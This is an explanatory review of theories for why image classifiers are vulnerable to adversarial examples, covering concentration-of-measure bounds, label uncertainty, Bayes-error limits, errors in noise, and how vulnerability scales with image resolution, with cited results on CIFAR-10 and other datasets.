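The "failed" in the fourth row applies to deep networks at the usual budgets. The RBF network did make fewer errors than the softmax classifier, and a deep version that learns well might do better.

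Two of the partly successful predictions also follow from the idea that networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data. If they do, networks trained on the same data should agree on wrong answers. Many of those patterns could also lie in directions where images vary little, which would explain why the tilt and the accuracy rose together on the rescaled digits.

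## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

If networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, or because their decision boundaries tilt towards the data, a better network could avoid adversarial examples. In 2018, some theorists argued from high-dimensional geometry that no network could, because every classifier that makes some mistakes must have adversarial examples, and perhaps even a perfect one must.

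The argument starts from the error region, the set of all inputs that a classifier labels wrongly. The probability that a natural input falls in this region is the ordinary error rate, α. An attacker who can move each input by up to ε succeeds on every input within ε of the region. The adversarial risk, the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds, is therefore the probability that a natural input falls in the region expanded by ε in every direction. A classifier with 1% error could have an adversarial risk of barely more than 1% or nearly 100%, depending on where its mistakes lie.

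A limit that holds for every classifier has to come from the error region that grows most slowly. The concentration function gives that minimum:

h(α, ε) = min P(E grown by ε), over all regions E with P(E) ≥ α

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call 1 − h the intrinsic robustness, the highest robustness that any classifier with an error rate of at least α can reach. It depends only on how the inputs are distributed and how distance is measured, not on the network, the training method or the correct labels. Because it uses the error-region definition of an attack, the limit does not apply to a perfect classifier.

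### How a 1% error comes within reach of most inputs

Suppose each input is a list of n independent numbers, all drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the error region contain every input whose first number is below −2.33, which is 1% of them. An attacker who can move an input by a distance of 1 does best by lowering only the first number. This reaches the error region from any input whose first number is below −1.33, which is about 9% of inputs. A distance of 2 raises the share to 37%, and a distance of 3 raises it to 75%.

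Other error regions do no better. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, shows that among all regions with the same probability, one with a flat boundary grows most slowly. The least possible adversarial risk is therefore

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The number of dimensions, n, does not appear in this formula, but it matters because a typical input has length √n. In 3,072 dimensions that is about 55, so a move of length 3 is only about 5% of the input's length, yet it reaches an error from three quarters of all inputs. Random noise of the same length is spread over all 3,072 numbers, so it typically changes the first one by about 0.05 and leaves the error rate at about 1%.

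In photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together, so the formula for independent inputs doesn't apply directly. If every input of a CIFAR-10 image did vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25 (roughly the real figure), the usual L2 budget of 0.5 would equal two standard deviations. A classifier with 5% error would then have an adversarial risk of at least 64%. But images made that way would look like television static, so the theorists needed assumptions that allowed for correlated pixels.

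### Spheres, generators and cubes

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues assumed that the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Among regions of equal probability on that sphere, a cap, the piece that a flat cut removes, gains probability most slowly as it expands. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, half of all points lie within about 0.10 of any cap that holds 1% of the probability, although two random points are typically 1.4 apart. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody soon extended the result to every distribution that concentrates strongly enough. Both theorems hold for any classifier with a noticeable error rate, but only if the data concentrate.

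Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used a model closer to photographs. They assumed that a generator turns a list z of d Gaussian numbers into an image, as many image-producing networks do. They also assumed that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. Any classifier that divides the images into classes also divides the lists z, and the Gaussian inequality applies to those lists. If no class covers more than half of the data, the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of size η or less is at least

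1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this is 83%. To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues rescaled the images so that their average length matched that of z, which is about √d. If L = 1, the perturbation is about 20% of an image's length when d = 100, and 2% when d = 10,000. For 2L to be small by this measure, the generator must be smooth and have many inputs.

This theorem is about whether a prediction changes, so it applies even to perfect classifiers, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues accepted that if small perturbations do not fool people, then smooth generators with very many inputs cannot describe natural images. The theorem alone does not establish whether people are vulnerable to small perturbations or the model of photographs is unsuitable.

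Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), dispensed with the generator. They placed the images in the cube where every input runs from 0 to 1 and assumed only that the probability density of each class never exceeds some number U. They considered any class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. In the corrected form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, the probability that an image of this class is misclassified already, or becomes so after a change of L2 length ε, is at least

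1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

With images spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the formula gives a probability of at least 85% at the usual perturbation limit of 0.5. But U grows very quickly when a class fills only part of the cube. Suppose a class occupies half the range in each of the 3,072 dimensions. Its volume is then 2^−3,072, so U is at least 2^3,072, and the formula gives a probability above zero only for perturbations longer than about 26, nearly half the cube's diagonal of 55. For the real image classes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured, the formula gives a negative number at realistic perturbation sizes, so it sets no limit on robustness.

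### Networks fall far short of the limits

Fawzi and colleagues tested their limit on CIFAR-10. They trained a generator with d = 100, estimated its smoothness, and calculated a perturbation size that must be enough to change any classifier's answer on at least a quarter of the images. They then measured the corresponding size for real networks. The figures below give these sizes as fractions of an image's length. In the first row, the altered image must be one that the generator can produce, so it stays on the generator's version of the data manifold.

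| Perturbation | Limit for any classifier | Ordinary Wide ResNet | Adversarially trained Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to other generated images | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Any | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 |

For unrestricted perturbations, the limit was 500 times the ordinary network's robustness and 50 times that of the adversarially trained one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the limit was 0.36, while a ResNet-101's robustness was 0.014. Fawzi and colleagues suspected that the limit in image space was too high because they had to estimate smoothness conservatively. When they measured perturbations by how far z moved, which avoids the smoothness assumption, the CIFAR-10 limit was only about four to six times the networks' robustness.

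A second theorem in the same paper shows that any classifier can be altered, without changing its answers on the generated manifold, so that its robustness to unrestricted perturbations is at least half its robustness on the manifold. The alteration replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. The two rows therefore need not differ by more than a factor of two, but they differ by a factor of about 30 for the ordinary network and about 4 for the adversarially trained one. Most of the ordinary network's weakness is thus off the generated manifold, where this geometry does not make it unavoidable. That fits the tilting account better than the account Fawzi and colleagues were testing.

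### Measuring how fast a real error region must grow

A more direct test is to estimate the concentration function from real images, without a generator. Gilmer and colleagues had made a rough attempt on MNIST. They found a region containing 1% of the digits. The average L2 distance from all the digits to this region was 6.59, more than four times the L2 limit of 1.5 that researchers have used to test robust digit classifiers.

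Mahloujifar and colleagues turned this into a general method. For L-infinity budgets, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, enclosed each cluster in a box, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They chose this design because a mistake inside a dense cluster would be within the perturbation budget of every image in the cluster, so a robust classifier should make its mistakes on unusual images. They adjusted the number of boxes and the share of images inside them until the error region contained the required share of images and grew as little as possible when expanded by the budget. They then measured this growth on separate test images. They proved that the exact solution to this search problem approaches the true concentration function as the numbers of boxes and images increase together.

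To compare their results with real networks, Mahloujifar and colleagues set the error rate to match that of the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best region they found had an adversarial risk of 29.21%, compared with 52.96% for the network. The network misclassified 12.70% of clean images, so the attack added about 40 percentage points, of which concentration could account for at most 17. On MNIST at 0.3, the risks were much closer, at 8.28% for the region and 10.70% for the network, and they suggested that this network was already near the intrinsic limit.

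That suggestion did not last. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces, regions that lie on one side of a flat boundary. They first tried both methods on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, for which they could calculate the right answer. For an error rate of 5% and a budget of one standard deviation per input, the true minimum is 25.95%. Half-spaces gave 26.37%, and boxes gave 89.75%. On image data too, half-spaces always produced the lower figure, as these results on test images show:

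| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Required error | Adversarial risk, boxes | Adversarial risk, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1% | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 5% | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 5% | 10.17% | 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5% | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

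A simple case shows why real images concentrate so little. If a classifier's only mistakes are on the brightest 5% of photographs, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 (an L-infinity limit) can cause new mistakes only on photographs whose average brightness is within 0.031 of the cutoff. Few photographs are that close, because many pixels brighten and darken together, which makes average brightness vary far more than 0.031 between photographs. Prescott and colleagues searched for directions with this property using principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most, and favoured those along which an L-infinity attacker cannot move an image far.

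The same effect appears with L2 budgets. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 region that grew only from 5.14% to 5.83% at a budget of 0.4905. The calculation with independent pixels gave 64% at almost the same budget. On MNIST, Mahloujifar and colleagues' estimate was 2.12% at an L2 budget of 1.5, while the best classifier of the time had an adversarial risk of 20%.

### Which way the estimates err

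The concentration function determines the maximum robustness a classifier can have. Each search returns a single region, and another may grow more slowly. Apart from sampling error, the estimated adversarial risk is therefore an upper bound on h, and the robustness calculated from it is a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. The half-space result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 puts the maximum robustness for classifiers with 5% error at 93.7% or higher.

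Not all of the papers keep to this direction of inference. Mahloujifar and colleagues in one place describe their figures as an estimated lower bound on the adversarial risk of existing classifiers, which would be correct only if the search had found the exact minimum. The figures can show that concentration forces little vulnerability on a classifier, but they can't show that it forces a lot, since a high estimate may only mean that the search was poor. On MNIST, for example, the apparent limit fell from about 7% to under 2% once the search improved.

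The estimates also do not show that anyone can train the robust classifier they describe. That classifier is correct everywhere outside the chosen region and wrong inside it, so constructing it requires the true labels. Prescott and colleagues say that it may or may not be learnable. Of the four possibilities that Bubeck and colleagues set out, the measurements weaken one argument for the possibility that no robust classifier exists. They do not show whether the obstacle is data, computation or the algorithm.

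### Labels bring the limit closer

The concentration function ignores labels, so the slowest-growing region can be one where a classifier is unlikely to make mistakes. For two classes drawn from two Gaussian clusters, Zhang and Evans (2021) proved in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the slowest-growing region lies at the far edge of one cluster, on the side away from the other class. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, and no sensible learning method would get them wrong while getting the inputs between the clusters right.

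To make the errors more realistic, they used CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how many people chose each label for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They defined an image's label uncertainty as

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label)

An image scores 0 if everyone gives it the dataset's label. If that label is "cat" and 90% of people say "cat" while 10% say "dog", the score is 0.2. An even split between the two scores 1, and a unanimous vote for a different label scores 2. Across the robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard, misclassified images averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

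Zhang and Evans then repeated the search, accepting only error regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a classifier with 8% clean error at 8/255, the estimated ceiling fell from 90% to 82%. The best model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%, which is 34 points short of perfect. Ordinary errors accounted for 8 of those points, plain concentration for about 2, and the requirement that errors fall on ambiguous images for another 8. The remaining 16 points were unexplained.

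Zhang and Evans call these ceilings upper bounds on achievable robustness, but the true ceiling may be higher because their search also returns only the best region it could find. The new search built its regions from small cubes rather than half-spaces, and this cruder shape may account for some of the 8 points. The threshold of 0.17 also comes from existing models, so the resulting limit applies to classifiers that make similar mistakes, which a better classifier might not make.

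Ambiguous images cannot explain most successful attacks. When Zhang and Evans let one robust model decline to answer on the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The largest possible gain was 1.2 points, so the model had been failing on most of those images. But attacks still succeeded on about 40% of the rest. More than 80% of the test images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, so at least half of this model's failures were on images whose labels hardly anyone disputes.

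### Reasons to think robust classifiers exist

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in real datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm, nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. A simple rule, giving each input the label of the nearest training image, is therefore robust on these images. An attacked image is at most 0.031 from its original and at least 0.18 from every training image of another class, so the attack always fails.

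Separation shows that no conflict between robustness and accuracy is built into the known images, which counts against the claim that robustness is impossible for this dataset. But it proves less than it seems to. Two images are at least 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm if they differ by 54 brightness levels in one colour channel of one pixel, and almost any two photographs differ by that much. The rule also needs the correct label of the original image, which a classifier doesn't have when it is given a new photograph. The nearest training image to a new photograph of a cat may well show a dog.

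Pal and colleagues (2023) worked out what a data distribution must look like for a robust classifier to exist. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' account of the result, at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The rate of shrinkage depends on the size of the permitted perturbation. Localisation alone is not enough, because two localised classes could lie side by side, but a robust classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. Real image classes are localised, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it practically impossible to check whether natural image classes are far enough apart.

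The two lines of theory are compatible, though some of the vocabulary is confusing. Pal and colleagues use "concentrated" to describe localised distributions, to which the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not usefully apply. If a class is spread thinly through the whole space, most of its members are near a boundary, but if it is packed into a small volume, there is room for a margin around it.

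### A lower limit from overlapping classes

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives a more pessimistic estimate. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. It is above zero whenever the same input could belong to more than one class, as when an unclear photograph could show either a cat or the back of a dog. For robustness, each image's label must also hold for every input within the budget. Zhang and Sun treat this requirement as a blurring of the class distributions, in which each image spreads its label over its surroundings, and prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. Even two classes with a sharp border start to overlap, because a point just beside the border receives labels from both sides.

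They calculated that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a program can prove that no permitted perturbation changes the answer, so it can underestimate true robustness, unlike accuracy under attack. The best certified accuracy they cite rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which is consistent with their limit.

The limit depends heavily on how they estimated the class distributions. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small cloud of probability around each known image and adds up the clouds. In 3,072 dimensions, a few thousand images per class leave almost all the space empty, so the width of the clouds largely determines how much the classes appear to overlap. Yang and colleagues' measurements of class separation show no sign of such overlap.

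The calculation is also hard to reconcile with attack results. Zhang and Sun derive the limit from the data alone, so it should apply to every classifier, however it was trained, and they find that it falls as the budget grows. But the adversarially trained network from 2023 that Salvatore and colleagues list kept 71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. A stronger attack might bring that figure below 67.49%, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the limit can be right only if existing attacks miss several per cent of the images that are vulnerable.

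### Errors in noise

Another geometric account makes no claim about what is possible for every classifier. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that the distance to the nearest adversarial example follows from how often a network fails on images with random noise. Take one image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input. If the nearest decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance d, the noise carries the image across it with probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting this equal to the observed error rate p and solving for d gives

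d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If a network labels 99% of noisy images correctly at σ = 0.1, the boundary is still only 0.23 from the clean image. Noise of that strength typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by 5.5, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image.

A single flat boundary can therefore produce errors that are close by but that random sampling almost never finds, the pattern that led Szegedy and colleagues to suggest that adversarial examples lie in pockets. Such a boundary also explains why good performance in noise offers so little protection. For the boundary to be 0.5 away, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to fall to about one in 3.5 million, which is far too low to measure with an ordinary test set.

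For a clean image, the formula is a prediction that could fail, because the boundary need not be flat. A network could have the same 1% error rate in noise even if all of its errors were more than 5 units from the clean image. Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the distances that attacks found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and reported good agreement for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy or attacked images. These networks are about as vulnerable to attack as one should expect from their error rates in noise.

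However, the formula's success does not favour geometry over rival explanations. The formula is exact for a linear classifier, and Fawzi and colleagues cite earlier proofs of a similar relation for certain families of classifiers, in which the adversarial perturbation is smaller than harmful random noise by a factor of about √n. The formula also leaves the cause of adversarial examples unexplained, because it does not show why networks make those errors in noise.

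If errors on noisy images and adversarial examples have the same source, reducing one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy in noise and that training on noise gave some protection against attacks. Several defences that only hid the gradient from attackers did not improve accuracy in noise. But adversarial training made networks worse at recognising images with fog or reduced contrast, so the link did not extend to every kind of corruption.

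*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turned the relation into a defence. Its classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the network's most common answer. If the network gives that answer on 99% of the copies at σ = 0.1, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.23 can change the result. Ford and colleagues' formula gives the same distance, but here it is guaranteed for a decision boundary of any shape. On ImageNet, the method certified 49% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.5.

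Training on noise without the vote has achieved less. It hardly helped the digit networks of Goodfellow and colleagues. This is unsurprising given the formula, because their attack had a length of 7, almost 50 times the standard deviation of the training noise on each pixel.

### Verdicts

| Account | Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of measure | Small error regions lie close to most real images | Failed | On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a region with 5.22% of the images grows only to 6.28% |
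| Smooth generators | No classifier can exceed the calculated limit | Untested | Networks are still 50 to 500 times below it on CIFAR-10 |
| Bounded densities | Image classes are spread widely enough for the limit to apply | Failed | Real classes are so localised that the formula gives a negative probability |
| Label uncertainty | Robust models fail mostly on ambiguous images | Partly confirmed | Their errors are more ambiguous than average, but at least half of one model's failures under attack are not |
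| Bayes error | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% | Untested | Certified results are below the limit, and accuracy under attack is above it |
| Errors in noise | Error rates in noise predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example | Confirmed | Good agreement on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though a linear classifier would show it too |
| Errors in noise | Robustness to noise and to attacks improves together | Partly confirmed | Holds for Gaussian noise, with a guarantee under voting, but not for fog or contrast |

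The first verdict applies to the image datasets researchers have measured, which all contain small images. The theorems still hold for spheres, Gaussian data and other distributions that do concentrate.

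## Does vulnerability grow with the number of input dimensions?

The image datasets that provide evidence against the concentration of measure explanation all contain small images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 inputs, while a photograph of 400 by 400 pixels has 480,000, and concentration should make the larger one easier to attack. The linear account and a later account based on the gradients of untrained networks also predict this, so the three differ only in how fast vulnerability should grow with the number of inputs, or under what conditions.

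### Three accounts, two rates

How fast vulnerability grows with the number of inputs n depends on whether one measures a perturbation by its L2 distance ε or by its mean squared error γ. The mean squared error is the squared change averaged over all inputs, so γ = ε²/n. When a picture gains pixels without changing its appearance, its L2 length grows as √n, so a perturbation must also grow as √n to remain equally visible. A perturbation whose L2 distance stays constant therefore becomes fainter as n rises.

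In the linear account, an attacker who changes each of n inputs by ε shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average weight size. The change needed per input would shrink as 1/n if m stayed fixed, but it usually doesn't, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Engineers start training from random weights with a typical size of about 1/√n, which keeps the spread of a sum over n inputs the same however large n is. This works for ordinary inputs because their contributions partly cancel. An attacker makes the contributions all push the score in the same direction, so the shift becomes εn/√n = ε√n.

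The concentration argument gives the same rate as this corrected version. Its limit for images in a cube depends on the L2 distance but not on n, if the maximum density of each class stays fixed. The last column of the table below applies each rate to enlarging images from 64 to 400 pixels per side, which multiplies n by 39.

| Account | Shortest L2 perturbation | Mean squared error | Fall in error, 64 to 400 pixels |
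|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed weight size | Falls as 1/√n | Falls as 1/n² | About 1,500-fold |
| Gradients, weights of size 1/√n | Constant | Falls as 1/n | 39-fold |
| Concentration, fixed density limit | At most constant | Falls at least as fast as 1/n | At least 39-fold |

The rate at which vulnerability grows with dimension can therefore test the original linear account, but it can't distinguish the gradient account from concentration. Concentration depends on how the data are spread and limits every classifier. In the gradient account, vulnerability depends on the network's weights and should appear even on data that would allow a robust classifier.

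### Larger images with nothing new in them

Shafahi and colleagues isolated the effect of dimension by adding inputs that contain no information. They replaced each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels and proved that the best achievable robustness then grows in proportion to the image's width. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at an L2 distance of ε, every classifier of the enlarged digits is equally vulnerable at bε, and the reverse is also true.

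One direction follows from adapting a robust classifier for small digits to large ones by averaging each b × b block of pixels before classifying. Averaging b² pixels shortens any perturbation by at least a factor of b, so an attack of length bε on the large digit becomes an attack of length at most ε on the small one. The mean squared error needed to defeat the best classifier therefore stays constant as the number of pixels grows.

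Ordinarily trained networks, however, became far easier to fool as the digits grew. The theorem rules out any change in the best classifier's relative robustness, so Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the training. Adversarially trained networks did follow the theorem. Each time the side length doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, the L2 distance they could withstand also doubled.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 by 56 digits, which have 3,136 inputs, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The networks for photographs were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so the number of inputs can't explain the difference between these two datasets. They attributed it to the greater complexity of the photographs, but the comparison doesn't isolate complexity, because recognising animals and vehicles differs from reading digits in many ways.

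Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 to test their predicted rate. They enlarged the photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The theory strictly applies only to untrained networks, but in these trained networks the sum of the absolute values of the loss's slopes, which governs how much damage an L-infinity attack can do, still grew in proportion to √n, as predicted. Accuracy on clean images did not change with size. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and eventually stopped it, though accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

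The attacks in this experiment changed each input by at most 0.08% of its range. That is about a fifth of one brightness level, so saving the image in the usual 256-level format would erase the change. A network's loss is close to linear over changes this small, which is where the gradient account is most likely to be right. The experiment supports the √n rate under those conditions, but it doesn't show that the rate holds at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which is 39 times larger and within which an ordinary network's loss curves strongly.

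They also found that the slopes on training images shrank during training and became independent of image size, while the slopes on test images grew and still scaled with √n. The growth with image size therefore comes from images outside the training set. The networks seem to have learned to be flat around the training examples while staying roughly as steep elsewhere as they were at initialization.

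Many networks shrink an image as they process it. The gradient account, unlike concentration, predicts that if a network does this only by averaging neighbouring values, its slopes should not grow with image size, because averaging over k values gives each a weight of 1/k, which is smaller than the usual 1/√k. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each of three designs and found that those with averaging layers were more robust, at nearly the same accuracy. But the gain was smaller than predicted, because training made their slopes about ten times steeper.

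### Real photographs at several resolutions

Copied pixels are a special case, because a real photograph gains detail as its resolution rises. In 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, keeping the subject the same. They used three collections: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of seeds from 15 vegetables; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 computer-generated images that a network must sort by the program that made them. For each collection and resolution, they trained each of four architectures once without a defence and once with each of three defences, making 192 networks in all.

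For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled it on each image it had classified correctly. They reported the mean squared error within which 90% of these attacks succeeded. On VegSeed, the figure for the most robust network fell about 15-fold, from 0.000667 at 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400 pixels.

Because they define the error as the squared change averaged over all n inputs, multiplying by n and taking the square root gives the L2 distance:

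- at 64 pixels, √(12,288 × 0.000667) = 2.9
- at 400 pixels, √(480,000 × 0.0000432) = 4.6

The total distance therefore rose by a factor of 1.6, even though the typical change to each input fell from 6.6 brightness levels to 1.7. Attacks do become easier as dimension grows in the sense that matters to a viewer, because the perturbation is fainter relative to the image. But the nearest misclassified image is farther away in absolute terms, although its distance grew by less than the factor of 6.25 needed to keep pace with the image's growth.

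The 15-fold figure also compares two different networks, since an EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at 400. With adversarial training at both resolutions, the error fell about 30-fold for the EfficientNet and 5.6-fold for the ResNet-50. Food-30 gives a cleaner comparison, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every resolution. Its error also fell 5.6-fold, and the L2 distance rose from about 2.0 to 5.2.

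None of the predicted rates fits all of these results. The original linear account implies a 1,500-fold fall in error, but the largest fall in any of the three collections was about 340-fold. The √n rate implies a 39-fold fall. On VegSeed and Food-30, error fell by less than that for every combination of architecture and defence, in some cases by only about 5-fold. On ResynthDB, under every defence, it fell by about 39-fold or more for MobileNet and ResNet-50, and by less for EfficientNet and a network built on CLIP (a model trained on images with captions). The images were the same, so the differences between architectures must come from the networks or their training. Differences between the collections probably depend partly on the task. The traces an image generator leaves are faint, and an attacker may need only a faint change to disguise them.

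The CLIP-based network resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so its number of inputs never changed. Its error still fell about 10-fold on VegSeed, so a larger network input did not cause the fall. The more likely causes are the finer detail in the images and, if the attack altered them before resizing, the greater number of values the attacker controlled.

Higher resolution can also help a defender. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank 256-pixel ImageNet photographs and found that adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness at the original size than at the smaller ones. This seems to conflict with the 2026 results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the strength of the training, so they could compare networks of equal accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used one recipe per defence, and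 their high-resolution networks were generally more accurate, so some of the robustness lost at high resolution may have been exchanged for accuracy.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues derived a more distinctive prediction from concentration. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer needs a larger perturbation than one who will accept any wrong answer, but the ratio between the two sizes should approach 1 as n grows. On VegSeed, the ratio fell from 3.8 at 64 pixels to 2.25 at 400. On Food-30, it fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB, it fell at first but finished higher than it began, at 3.9, and they attributed the rise to numerical noise in very small perturbations. However, the theorem assumes a fixed limit on the density of each class, and their measurements show that real images do not satisfy this.

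### Image classes shrink as resolution rises

Those measurements concern localisation, or how small a volume each class occupies. For each class, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so this mean shrank from 45% of the cube's side to about 5%. λ also rose in the other two collections.

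Because the box shrinks this quickly, the concentration limit gets weaker as images grow. Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a probability above zero only if the mean squared error exceeds roughly λ/π. That threshold is 0.25 at 32 pixels, equivalent to changing every input by half its range, and 0.93 at 96 pixels, close to swapping black and white everywhere. Real attacks succeed with an error below 0.001.

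The exact values of λ are uncertain. Measuring the volume requires more images than each image has inputs, and VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues added flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed copies until each class had at least 30,000. An image at 96 pixels has 27,648 inputs, and a sample only slightly larger than that makes the box look thinner than it is. For independent images, a standard formula gives an excess in λ of about 0.4, a small part of the increase. The excess could be larger here because the copies are not independent.

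Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had expected this result, having argued years earlier that image distributions become more peaked as resolution rises, because neighbouring pixels become more alike, and that higher resolution should therefore help a classifier. They concluded that researchers should look for the fault in the classifiers rather than the images. The 2026 measurements fit that view better than the concentration explanation, since the networks became easier to attack while the images moved further from the conditions under which the theorems make attacks unavoidable. But localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the growing vulnerability.

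### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that the dimension that matters is neither that of the image nor that of the data. It belongs to what they call the network's perceptual manifold for a class c, the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class:

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of inputs and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

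(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where each λⱼ is now the variance of the samples along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in one direction only, and D if they vary equally in all directions.

Measured by participation ratio, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's set has about 3,060 dimensions, while natural images of one class have about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives 500 or more for the network's set and about 20 for natural images. The network's figure is about 300 times the images' figure by the first method and roughly 25 times or more by the second.

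To connect dimension with vulnerability, they worked out how far a random image lies from a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6 on average. For D = 3,072 this term is about 509 when d = 20 and only 2 when d = 3,060. The second term covers any remaining distance to the ellipsoid's surface. In their simulations, the total squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

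The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, whereas an L-infinity attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74 in L2 distance. The model also doesn't match a real network, whose confidence varies continuously. Any image the network accepts with more than 90% confidence has a small neighbourhood of images that it also accepts, so strictly speaking the set of accepted images always has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, not the d in the formula.

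Salvatore and colleagues derived two predictions, that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets and that random images should lie farther from those sets. Both held in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, still about 25 times that of natural images. The squared distance from a noise image to the set rose from near zero to about 600. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for the three classes with the lowest participation ratios looked like a horse, a dog and a deer. A network with 60% robust accuracy also produced a recognisable dog and horse, but samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy were unrecognisable.

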